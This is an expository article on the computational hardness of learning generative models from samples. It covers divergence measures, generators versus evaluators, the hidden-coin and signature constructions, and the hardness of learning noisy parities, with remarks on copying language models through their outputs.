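# The computational hardness of learning generative models from samples

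## What does it mean to learn a distribution from samples?

A generative model produces new objects at random, such as sentences or images, some more often than others. Distribution learning studies the reverse task, in which an observer sees only the objects and tries to build a procedure that produces them with the same frequencies. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, traces the statistical side of the subject to Fisher and Wald, who studied how to estimate a distribution from data. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, focused on how much computation the task takes. This question now matters in practice because companies sell text from language models whose parameters they keep private, and a customer or competitor can try to train an imitation on the text.

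### A language model as a distribution over strings

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special end token. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws the end token.

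Suppose a small model starts a text with "the" with probability 0.4. After "the" it gives "cat" 0.1, after "the cat" it gives "slept" 0.05, and after "the cat slept" it gives the end token 0.5. The complete string then has probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.001, so it turns up about once in a thousand texts. The general rule, which *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) writes in the same form, is

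$$p(w_1 \dots w_T) = p(w_1)\,p(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots p(w_T \mid w_1 \dots w_{T-1})\;p(\text{end} \mid w_1 \dots w_T).$$

This gives every finite string a probability, and if these probabilities add up to 1, a language model is a probability distribution over strings. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example where they don't, a model in which the symbol *b* can only be followed by another *b*. Any text that reaches *b* never ends, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to less than 1. Much of learning theory avoids this problem by fixing the string length, written *n* from here on. A prompt fixes the first tokens and leaves a distribution over what follows.

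### Distance between an original and a copy

A copy will rarely match the original exactly, so the theory needs a measure of error. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, where an event is any set of strings ("the text mentions a cat"). It also equals half the sum of the differences on single strings:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)| = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

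Take an original P and a copy Q that can each produce only three strings.

| String | Original P | Copy Q |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| no | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| maybe | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The differences are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, which sum to 0.40, so the total variation distance is half of that, 0.20. The event "the answer is not yes" attains this distance, since it has probability 0.5 under P and 0.3 under Q. If someone receives one string, drawn from P or Q with equal probability, and has to guess which distribution it came from, the best possible guesser is right (1 + 0.20)/2 = 60% of the time.

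The other standard measure is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the expected extra log loss from using one distribution to predict another. The log loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it, which makes the divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For the table, this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.2) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ 0.117 nats (natural-log units), or 0.168 bits. Compressing the original's output with a code designed for the copy therefore takes 0.168 extra bits per string on average. KL is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 0.099 nats.

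KL also penalizes omissions much more heavily. If the copy gives "yes" probability 0.75, "no" 0.25 and "maybe" 0, the total variation distance rises only to 0.25, but the KL divergence from the original becomes infinite, because the copy rules out a string that the original produces a quarter of the time. Top-k sampling, a common setting in which a program draws only from the k most probable tokens, can cause this in an otherwise good copy. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2 with KL in nats, which guarantees that a small KL divergence means a small total variation distance. The reverse does not hold.

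KL also suits language models because the KL divergence over whole strings equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the original produces. Training a model to lower its next-token log loss on the original's text therefore lowers the KL divergence over whole strings. Small errors add up in this sum, so a copy with an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token has a KL divergence of 1 nat over a thousand tokens. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.71.

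### Efficient learning

Learning a distribution over long strings is infeasible without prior knowledge. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (Aamand, Aliakbarpour et al., 2025) notes that the number of samples needed to come within total variation distance ε of an arbitrary distribution grows in proportion to the number of possible strings, and there are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. Theorists therefore assume that the target is an unknown member of a class the learner knows, such as the distributions that networks of a certain design can express.

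Kearns and colleagues took their definition from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for learning yes-or-no rules from labelled examples. A learner receives independent samples from the target, along with an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. For every target in the class, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis (its guess at the distribution) that lies within ε of the target. The learner is allowed to fail with probability δ because its samples may be unrepresentative, as when a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row. The learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for feasibility, and exponential time grows far faster. At n = 1000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits.

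Kearns and colleagues measured error in KL divergence, while many later papers use total variation. Papers also differ in whether the hypothesis is a program that produces strings or one that computes their probabilities, and a class can be learnable with one kind of hypothesis but not the other.

### Few samples, too much computation

Drawing a sample takes time, so an efficient learner can use only polynomially many samples. But even when that many samples are enough to learn the distribution, there may be no efficient algorithm for doing so.

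The simplest case is a finite class of N candidate distributions, one of which is the target. The learner can use a method that goes back to Yatracos (1985). For each pair of candidates, it takes the set of strings to which the first gives more probability than the second. The probabilities that the two candidates give this set differ by exactly their total variation distance. The learner estimates the target's probability of each set as the fraction of samples that fall into it, then picks the candidate whose largest difference from these estimates is smallest.

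Suppose every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth. The true candidate then mismatches by at most ε/2 everywhere, and so does the winner, since the learner chose it for having the smallest mismatch. On the set that separates the two they can differ by at most ε, so the winner lies within total variation ε of the target. It remains to count samples. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), an estimate from m samples misses by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any estimate fails is below N²e^(−mε²/2), which drops to δ once

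$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2\ln N + \ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The formula depends on N only through its logarithm. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 280,000 strings. Other methods give different constants. For N generators of binary tokens, Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that m complete samples are enough for an expected KL divergence of at most ln(N + 1)/m. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, 35,000 strings bring this bound below 0.02 nats.

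The logarithm is also unavoidable in general. Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026) show this in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* with N distributions that are at least 3ε apart but so similar that each sample gives only about ε² of information about which is the target. Identifying the target requires about ln N of information, and therefore on the order of ln N/ε² samples.

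The target does not have to be on the list of candidates. This matters for copying, since a copier has no reason to think that its candidates include the original. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) states that Yatracos' theorem guarantees an error of at most three times that of the best candidate, plus ε, with the same order of samples as when the target is on the list. Kale and colleagues reduce the factor to two with a learner that may output a distribution outside the list. However, the learner can pick a good candidate without being able to measure how good it is. Aamand and colleagues note that estimating the distance between an unknown distribution and even a single fixed one takes nearly as many samples as there are possible strings.

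The method above compares all pairs of candidates, so its running time grows at least as N². *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as N/ε² times ln(N/δ). This is close to the best possible for any method that looks at each candidate, since looking alone takes N steps. But even N steps are too many when there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹. A machine that had checked 10¹⁸ candidates per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

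A big class can be easy to learn. Consider strings of 1000 independent bits, where each position is 1 with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. This class also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, but a learner doesn't need to list them. It can check separately whether ones or zeros are in the majority at each position, and with 576 strings it gets all thousand positions right with 99% probability. Hardness results concern classes for which no such shortcut seems to exist.

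### How a hardness proof works

No one knows how to prove unconditionally that a class has no efficient learner. For the classes of interest, such a proof would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science by showing that P differs from NP. Researchers therefore rely on reductions. They start from a problem that experts believe no efficient algorithm can solve, often one from cryptography, and show how to quickly turn any instance of it into data that look like samples from some member of the class. If an efficient learner existed, they could run it on these samples and use its hypothesis to solve the original problem. So if the problem is intractable, no efficient learner exists.

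Doron-Arad and colleagues give a recent hardness result for a simple kind of token generator. They start from learning parity with noise, a problem in which a hidden rule labels strings of bits and a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. They rewrite each bit string as a prompt and keep its noisy label as the final token of the model's output. A learner that estimated the probabilities of those final tokens well could predict the hidden rule, which would contradict the assumption that the problem is hard.

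The conclusion assumes that the puzzle has no fast algorithm. It is also a worst-case claim, because an efficient learner has to succeed on every distribution in the class. Adding a family of cryptographically scrambled distributions to the biased bits above makes the class hard to learn, although each of the original members is as easy as before. For the same reason, a proof that some networks of a given design are hard to copy leaves open whether a network trained on human text is among them. If a small class is hard to learn, so is every class that contains it, as long as the learner may output any efficient hypothesis. Theorems about toy models therefore apply to larger classes that include them. The theorems describe growth as n increases, and they don't give the amount of computation needed to copy one model of fixed size.

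### What the copier can see

So far the learner has had only passive samples, which are strings drawn from the distribution with no choice of prefix. A learner trying to copy an existing model may also be able to choose prefixes, see probabilities as well as text, or both.

| | Text only | Text and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No choice of prefix | Passive samples, such as posts collected from the web | Logged outputs with a probability beside each token |
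| Learner chooses the prefix | Conditional queries | Conditional queries with probability access |

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) makes the bottom row precise with two oracles, idealised interfaces that each answer one kind of question. The conditional sampling oracle takes any prefix and returns a fresh random continuation, drawn with the model's own probabilities. The exact conditional probability oracle takes a prefix and a continuation and returns the probability of the continuation given the prefix. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) works with conditional queries, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) with an oracle for logits, the raw scores that a network converts into next-token probabilities. All three papers use the extra access to get around computational hardness, though how much each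 kind helps depends on the class being learned.

Commercial interfaces fall between these idealisations. An interface could return probabilities for anywhere from no tokens to the entire vocabulary, and according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), typical commercial ones return them for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Some also let the user change the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, so the copier can sample from several related distributions. Interfaces also differ in which prefixes the copier can choose. A conditional query allows any prefix, including one that stops partway through the model's own answer, while a chat window that accepts only the user's message gives the copier less choice.

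## Is producing strings the same task as computing their probabilities?

Replacing the original source requires a program that produces strings, while compressing the source's output or estimating how likely it was to write a given passage requires a program that returns probabilities. Kearns and colleagues call the first program a generator and the second an evaluator, and they found that an efficient learner can sometimes construct one but not the other.

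Generators and evaluators can both be defined as Boolean circuits, fixed networks of logic gates, whose size grows at most polynomially with the string length n. A generator for a distribution D receives uniformly random bits and outputs each n-bit string y with probability exactly D(y). An evaluator for D receives y and outputs the number D(y).

Kearns and colleagues call a learner's circuit ε-good if its distribution is within KL divergence ε of the target. A class is efficiently learnable with a generator if an efficient learner can output an ε-good generator, and with an evaluator if it can output an ε-good evaluator. Learning with a generator is now usually called "learning to sample", though Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, calls it "learning to create". Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022), in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation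 for density modelling*, call the two tasks generative modelling and density modelling.

### Converting one into the other

With unlimited computation the difference disappears. Tewari gives the formula that turns a generator g with r random input bits into an evaluator:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{|\{b \in \{0,1\}^r : g(b) = x\}|}{2^r}.$$

An evaluator can compute the probability of a string x by running the generator g on every possible input and counting how often x comes out. If g uses three random bits and prints "yes" on five of the eight possible inputs, then "yes" has probability 5/8. Conversely, a program that can compute probabilities can generate strings by laying the probabilities of all strings end to end on the line from 0 to 1, picking a random point, and outputting the string whose segment contains it. Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* studies a related problem, in which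 an eavesdropper learns to imitate someone who holds a secret key, and treats the two kinds of learning as equivalent when the eavesdropper has unlimited time.

These conversions take exponential time. A generator with 300 random bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. Running it a million times and counting the outputs gives good estimates for common strings, but a string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ will almost certainly never appear, and nearly every long text is that rare.

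### OR gates: a generator without an evaluator

The first example that Kearns and colleagues give is a circuit with one layer of n OR gates. Each gate reads at most k random input bits and outputs 1 if any of them is 1. Gates can share input bits, which correlates their outputs. The interesting case is small k. A gate with thirty inputs outputs 0 only about once in a billion runs, so a learner can simply guess 1.

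Computing exact probabilities is intractable even for k = 3. The proof starts from the problem of counting the settings of bits x₁, x₂, … that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "xᵢ or xⱼ is 1". This problem is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting a puzzle's solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check. Most experts believe no efficient algorithm solves it.

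The circuit has an input for each xᵢ and an extra input zᵢⱼ for each pair. For each pair, it outputs wᵢⱼ, a copy of zᵢⱼ, and yᵢⱼ, the OR of zᵢⱼ, xᵢ and xⱼ. In the target output string, every yᵢⱼ is 1, and wᵢⱼ is 0 for pairs on the list and 1 for the rest. For pairs off the list, zᵢⱼ must be 1, which makes yᵢⱼ 1 too. For pairs on the list, zᵢⱼ must be 0, so yᵢⱼ is 1 only if xᵢ or xⱼ is. The circuit therefore outputs this string exactly when the z bits take the required values and the x bits satisfy the list.

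With three bits and the conditions "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", five of the eight settings satisfy both conditions. The three z bits take the required values with probability 1/8, so the string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Multiplying by 64 gives the number of satisfying settings. The circuit is the same for every list of conditions on a given number of bits, so even knowing the full circuit doesn't make the probabilities easy to compute.

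This argument doesn't quite prove that learning with an evaluator is hard, because the strings it uses are extremely rare and an ε-good evaluator may be wrong about rare strings. Kearns and colleagues therefore call efficient learning with an evaluator "unlikely" for this class.

A learner can find an exact generator. A gate outputs 0 only if all its inputs are 0, so a gate with three inputs outputs 0 with probability 1/8. Several gates all output 0 only if every input that feeds any of them is 0. If the gates read u distinct inputs in total, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵘ. The learner estimates this probability from samples. Because it can only be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a rough estimate gives u exactly.

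The number of distinct inputs that a group of gates reads can reveal how the gates are wired. Suppose three gates have two inputs each, and every pair outputs 0 together in 1/8 of the samples. Each pair then reads three distinct inputs, so the two gates share one. Either a single input feeds all three gates, or each pair shares a different input. In the first case, the three gates read four inputs in total and all output 0 in 1/16 of the samples. In the second, they read three inputs, and the frequency is 1/8.

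The general algorithm reconstructs the gates one at a time. It sorts the inputs found so far into blocks, putting two inputs in the same block if they feed exactly the same gates. Inputs in a block are interchangeable, so for each new gate the algorithm only has to count its connections to each block. It gets these counts from inclusion–exclusion, the rule that relates sizes of unions to sizes of overlaps. It doesn't have to examine every group of gates, because membership in at most k of the earlier gates is enough to identify a block, and unions of at most 2 log₂ k + 2 gates contain all the necessary information. The finished circuit matches the original up to the names of the inputs, so its KL divergence from the target is zero.

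For fixed k, the running time is polynomial in n, but it contains the factor (2k)^(2k + log₂ k + 1), which is about five million for k = 3 and 2 × 10¹³ for k = 5.

The kind of gate matters. If the gates compute parities (whether the number of 1s among their inputs is odd), each output bit is either a parity of earlier output bits or an independent fair coin flip. Kearns and colleagues show that a learner can tell which by solving linear equations, which gives it both a generator and an evaluator. A string that satisfies all the parity relations has probability 2⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of coin-flip bits, and any other string has probability 0.

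### The hidden coin

OR-gate distributions probably have no small evaluator for a learner to find. Kearns and colleagues also built a class, which they call the hidden coin, in which every distribution has both a small generator and a small evaluator, but an efficient learner can find only the generator.

It uses arithmetic modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. Take N = 21. Twelve of the numbers from 1 to 20 share no factor with 21, and squaring any of them modulo 21 gives 1, 4 or 16, which are called the quadratic residues. Multiplying these by 5 modulo 21 gives 5, 20 and 17, which are non-residues.

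Each distribution in the class has a secret pair of primes with product N, a probability r, and a non-residue z. To produce a string, the generator picks a random x that shares no factor with N. It outputs x² modulo N with probability r, and z times x² modulo N otherwise. The string also includes N. With N = 21, z = 5 and r = 0.7, each of 1, 4 and 16 has probability 0.7/3 ≈ 0.233, and each of 5, 17 and 20 has probability 0.1.

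Anyone who knows the factors 3 and 7 can work out how the coin landed. For example, 17 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and no square does, so 17 came from tails. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors when N has hundreds of digits. The quadratic residue assumption is that, without the factors, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of number apart noticeably better than by guessing.

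The choice of z matters because the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute without the factors, can reveal the coin tosses. The symbol is +1 for a number that is a square modulo both primes or neither, and −1 for a number that is a square modulo exactly one. The non-residues 5, 17 and 20 aren't squares modulo 3 or modulo 7, so they have symbol +1, like the residues. But with z = 2, tails would produce 2, 8 and 11, which are squares modulo 7 but not modulo 3. Their symbol is −1, so anyone could recover every coin toss by computing it. The hard cases are those where z has symbol +1. The definition by Kearns and colleagues allows any non-residue, so their class also has easy members, but an efficient learner has to succeed on every member, including the hard ones.

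The learner that finds a generator stores its samples and never reads the coin. To make a fresh string, it picks a stored number at random and multiplies it by the square of a random x. The result is equally likely to be any number of the same type, residue or non-residue, as the stored number. If the stored number is 17 and x is 2, the result is 17 × 4 = 68, which is 5 modulo 21, another non-residue. If the stored number is 4 and x is 10, then 10² is 16 modulo 21, and 4 × 16 = 64 is 1 modulo 21, another residue.

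The copy therefore produces residues with probability r̂, the fraction of residues among the stored samples. Its total variation distance from the target is |r − r̂|. With 10,000 samples and r = 0.7, this distance is usually below 0.01, although the learner cannot compute r̂.

Kearns and colleagues omit the proof that learning an evaluator is hard, calling it straightforward. One way to prove it is to set r = 1, so that only residues come out. Anyone can then make samples by squaring random numbers, without knowing the factors of N. Suppose an efficient learner turned these samples into a good evaluator. The evaluator would have to put nearly all its probability on residues. Since about a quarter of the numbers below N are residues, it would give a typical residue a probability of about 4/N and a typical non-residue much less. To classify an unknown number, one could multiply it by a random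 square, which makes it typical of its kind, and check the probability the evaluator gives the product. This would break the assumption that residues are hard to tell from non-residues without the factors of N.

### Learning by storing the sample

The hidden-coin generator makes new strings rather than replaying its samples. A program that only replayed samples would be almost as far from the target as possible, since the target spreads its probability over an enormous number of strings. But the generator needs its whole sample to make new strings. With a 2048-bit N, 10,000 stored numbers take about 2.6 megabytes, and halving the error requires four times as many. The target has a far shorter description, since its two primes and z fit in about 500 bytes, plus a few more for r. One residue, one non-residue and the value of r would also be enough if the learner could tell which samples were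 residues.

Kearns and colleagues conjecture that, for any efficient learner of this class, the size of the hypothesis must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/ε. This cannot happen in the PAC model for yes-or-no rules, where Robert Schapire, one of the co-authors, had proved that any efficiently learnable class has an efficient learner whose hypothesis grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Moni Naor later announced that some distributions do require the faster growth, whether the hypothesis is a generator or an evaluator.

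### Labelled examples

The same asymmetry appears in a more ordinary setting, where each string is a random input x followed by a yes-or-no label f(x), for an unknown rule f. An evaluator for this distribution reveals the label of any x, since we can compare the probabilities of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1". So if f is hard to learn from examples, an evaluator is hard to learn too. Pirnay and colleagues state this implication in general form. A generator isn't necessarily hard to learn, because it chooses x itself.

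For example, let π be a scrambling function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can undo. Let each string contain a description of π, the scrambled value x = π(s) of a random s, and the last bit of s. A generator can pick s first and then compute the rest. An evaluator is given x and, assuming that π hides the last bit of s, has to undo the scrambling to check it. The noisy parity distributions in the next section also have this form, and the hardness proof by Kearns and colleagues for these distributions applies only to evaluators.

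### Naor's converse: an evaluator without a generator

A generator can also be harder to learn than an evaluator. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) gives a class of distributions for which an efficient learner can find an evaluator, but constructing a generator that approximates the target is infeasible. In Tewari's summary, public information is enough to compute the probability of any outcome, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function. Experts believe this is intractable without a secret key.

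Digital signatures show that computing a string's probability can be easy even when producing strings is hard. In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Suppose every message has exactly one valid signature, and let each sample consist of the public key, a random n-bit message and its signature. The evaluator takes the public key from any sample and checks the signature on the string it receives. If the signature is valid, the probability is 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise it is 0. A generator learned from these samples would have to produce valid signatures on new messages without the secret key, which is forgery.

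The distribution must rule out two shortcuts that worked in the earlier examples. In the scrambling example, the generator could choose s first and work forwards, so here it must be hard to choose a signature first and then find a message that matches it. In the hidden coin example, the generator could turn old samples into new ones. Cryptographers design signature schemes to prevent this, so that a forger who has seen many signed messages still can't sign a new one.

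De, Diakonikolas and Servedio (2012), in *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation*, use signatures to prove a hardness result for natural classes. Their learner sees random solutions to an unknown set of conditions and must produce a program that outputs nearly uniform random solutions. Assuming that known signature schemes are secure, they show that no algorithm can do this in less than exponential time for 3-CNF formulas, where each condition involves at most three bits. This holds even if the learner is given the formula along with polynomially many random solutions. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for the case of a single linear inequality.

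Computing a solution's probability can be harder than checking that it is a solution. Under the uniform distribution over a formula's M solutions, each has probability 1/M, and M may be hard to compute. The signature example avoids this problem because the number of valid strings is known in advance to be 2ⁿ.

Samples can also make generation tractable when a description alone does not. De and colleagues show that, if it is hard to decide whether two networks are the same up to relabelling (the graph isomorphism problem), there is a puzzle whose solutions are intractable to generate from its description, but a learner given random solutions can generate more. The stored samples of the hidden coin have a similar role.

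Xiao concludes that individual classes can't settle which kind of learning is harder, because different classes suggest opposite answers. Xiao instead studies the class of all distributions that circuits up to a given size can generate. An efficient algorithm that learns generators for this class would also yield an efficient learner for every yes-or-no rule that small circuits can compute, as long as an efficient program can produce the inputs.

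### Language models and hidden variables

A language model with visible next-token probabilities is both a generator and an evaluator. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole string is the product of the next-token probabilities the model uses to generate it, so generating a thousand-token text and computing its probability each take about a thousand next-token computations. Tewari contrasts such models with generative adversarial networks, which turn random noise into an image but provide no way to compute the image's probability.

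An evaluator for whole strings doesn't automatically provide next-token probabilities. Finding the probability of a token after a given prefix requires adding up the probabilities of all the strings that continue the prefix with that token. In the signature example, an efficient program that computed next-bit probabilities from public information could also generate a message's signature bit by bit. That would be forgery, so the security of the signatures rules out such a program.

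People usually copy a model by training another network to predict the next token. A good next-token predictor is a good evaluator, so every hardness result for evaluators applies to this method, even when the copier only wants to produce text. If the quadratic residue assumption holds, for example, no efficiently trained next-token predictor can come close to the target on hidden-coin strings, although the simple program that stores its samples can.

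The evaluator can disappear when part of the generation process is out of sight. If a model first draws a hidden value h and then a visible string y, the probability of the string is

$$p(y) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(y \mid h).$$

Each term in the sum may be easy to compute, but there may be far too many of them. In the OR-gate circuit, h is the setting of the input bits. The joint probability of a setting and its output is trivial to compute, so the difficulty is entirely in the sum. Tewari describes the same obstacle in two kinds of image generator. A variational autoencoder draws a hidden vector and decodes it into an image, and a diffusion model passes through a sequence of unseen noisy images. In both, the exact probability of an image is an integral over all the possible hidden vectors or noisy sequences, so developers train these models on a bound they can compute.

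Some sums of this kind are easy to compute. A machine that moves at random among a small number of hidden states can follow exponentially many paths, but a program can add up their probabilities one symbol at a time by keeping a running total for each state. Kearns and colleagues note that such machines have both small generators and small evaluators. No such shortcut is available in general for a language model that shows only its answer, where h is the whole hidden reasoning text. A user who can repeat the question can still estimate the probability of a one-word answer by counting how often it comes back, but an answer of several paragraphs may never recur.

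## Why are noisy parities hard to learn from samples?

A noisy parity distribution produces n random bits followed by a label bit. The label is first set to the parity of a secret subset S of the n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1 and 0 otherwise. The distribution then flips the label with a fixed probability η. If η = 0.1, about one label in ten is wrong.

With n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the bits 1011 have parity 0, because the first and third bits are both 1. The source therefore produces 10110 with probability 0.9/16 = 0.05625 and 10111 with probability 0.1/16 = 0.00625. Each of the 32 possible strings has one of these two probabilities. Nietner (2023), in *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn*, gives the general formula for bits x and label y:

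$$D(x,y)=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,2^{-n} & \text{if } y \text{ is the parity of } x \text{ on } S,\\ \eta\,2^{-n} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Anyone who knows S can write a generator and an evaluator in a few lines of code. To anyone else, the samples look almost entirely random. The label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and this remains true given the bits at any group of positions that leaves out even one member of S, because the missing bit randomizes the parity. If S has 500 members, the learner sees no pattern until it looks at all 500 together.

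### Linear algebra finds the subset when there is no noise

When η = 0, every sample gives a linear equation about S. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Four samples from the example above give four equations.

| Bits | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |

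Adding the first two equations cancels s₂ and gives s₁ + s₃ = 0. Adding that to the last equation leaves s₄ = 0, so s₂ = 0. The first two equations then give s₁ = s₃ = 1. This procedure, Gaussian elimination, needs slightly more than n samples. For n = 1000 it takes about a billion bit operations, which a laptop does in under a second.

If noise flips the second label to 0, the same steps give {2, 3, 4}, which shares only one member with the true subset. The mistake can't be detected from the four equations. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) describes the change from noiseless to noisy parities as "a striking phase transition".

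The learner can detect a wrong subset with more samples, because the true subset disagrees with about 10% of fresh labels and any wrong one disagrees with about half. So checking a candidate is easy, and the difficulty lies in finding the right one.

### Adding equations amplifies the errors

Elimination works by adding equations, and each addition makes the result less reliable. The sum of two labels is right if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove by induction that the sum of t labels is right with probability

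$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\eta)^t.$$

For η = 0.1 the second term is half of 0.8ᵗ, which shrinks quickly.

| Labels added | Probability that the sum is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.554 |
| 20 | 0.506 |
| 50 | 0.500007 |

On 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 equations to isolate each unknown, which leaves an advantage of seven in a million over random guessing. A learner could repeat the elimination on fresh samples and take a majority vote, but it would need billions of repetitions to detect an advantage that small. On 1,000 bits, elimination adds about 500 equations per unknown, and the advantage is around 10⁻⁴⁹.

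Avoiding errors works better than averaging them out. The learner can pick 100 samples with independent equations, solve them as if every label were right, and check the answer on other samples. All 100 labels are right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, so this succeeds after about 38,000 tries. Each try takes about a million bit operations, so the 100-bit problem is easy.

For 1,000 bits the same method takes about 2¹⁵² tries, which is too many to run. The obstacle is computing time, not the number of samples. A label with noise 0.1 carries 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.531 bits of information, where H(0.1) ≈ 0.469 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a tenth of the time. Specifying S takes 1,000 bits, so about 1,900 samples contain enough information. With a few more samples and unlimited time, a learner could find S by comparing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets with the labels.

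Guessing a batch with exactly two wrong labels is a faster attack than guessing a perfect one. Among batches of 1,000, those with two wrong labels are about 6,000 times as common, and after one elimination a program can test all 499,500 possible pairs of errors with less work than the elimination took. About 2¹³⁹ eliminations are therefore enough.

### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to isolate unknowns with much shorter sums, but it needs many more samples. They divide each example into *a* blocks of *b* bits. The algorithm groups the examples by their last block, and within each group it adds one example to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros. With two blocks of four bits, for example, 1101 0110 and 0111 0110 have the same last block, and their sum is 1010 0000. The algorithm then does the same with the block before it, and so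 on, until only the first block can contain ones.

Each surviving string is a sum of 2^(a−1) original examples. If about 2ᵇ strings survive, there is a 63% chance that one is 1000…0, and the sum of the labels of the examples that form it is a noisy guess at whether position 1 belongs to S. Repeating the process on fresh samples and taking the majority guess determines whether it does. Rotating the positions and doing the same finds the other members of S.

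Using more blocks reduces the number of samples needed per run, but it makes the sums longer and so the votes noisier. Blum and colleagues set the number of blocks, a, to half of log₂ n, which gives sums of about √n/2 examples and a total of 2^O(n/log n) samples and steps. Trying all subsets takes 2ⁿ steps, so the algorithm divides the exponent by a constant multiple of log n.

At n = 1000 this version is slower than guessing batches. Its best choice is seven blocks of 143 bits, with 64 terms in each sum. A run uses about 2¹⁴⁶ samples and the vote needs about 2⁴¹ runs, so the total is about 2¹⁸⁷ samples. But it wastes nearly all the sums it makes. If a program instead uses every surviving string to score all possible choices of S within the first block, one run with eight blocks of 125 bits is enough. By the same rough arithmetic, this takes about 2¹²⁸ samples and 2¹³⁵ steps. A carefully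 tuned attack would probably do somewhat better, but nobody copying a model could collect anything like 2¹²⁸ samples. Lyubashevsky's variant needs only slightly more than n samples, but its running time grows faster, as 2^O(n/log log n).

*Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes these two algorithms as the state of the art and notes that researchers often assume their running times are optimal. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still gives 2^O(n/log n) as the best known running time. Both algorithms' running times are growth rates with unspecified constants, so they don't determine how much computation a particular 1,000-bit problem requires.

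### The LPN assumption

The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is that for some constant η between 0 and 1/2, no efficient algorithm can learn parities from uniformly random examples with noise rate η. Kearns and colleagues called it the Noisy Parity Assumption. It matters that η is constant, because a batch of n samples is free of errors with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. If η shrank in proportion to 1/n, an efficient algorithm could draw batches until one had no errors and solve for the parity.

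Some results need stronger versions of the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs* lists three, which rule out algorithms faster than roughly 2^(n/log n), 2^(n^(1−α)) for some constant α between 0 and 1, and 2^((log n)^(1+c)) for some constant c > 0. Each implies the next, and even the last rules out polynomial-time algorithms.

For noisy parities, a typical subset is as hard to learn as the worst one, whereas hardness results usually concern the worst member of a class. A learner can pick a random subset R and add the parity of x on R to every label. If the hidden subset is S, the new labels are noisy parities for the set of positions in exactly one of S and R, which is uniformly random whatever S is. So an algorithm that worked for even 1% of subsets would work for all of them after a few hundred random choices of R.

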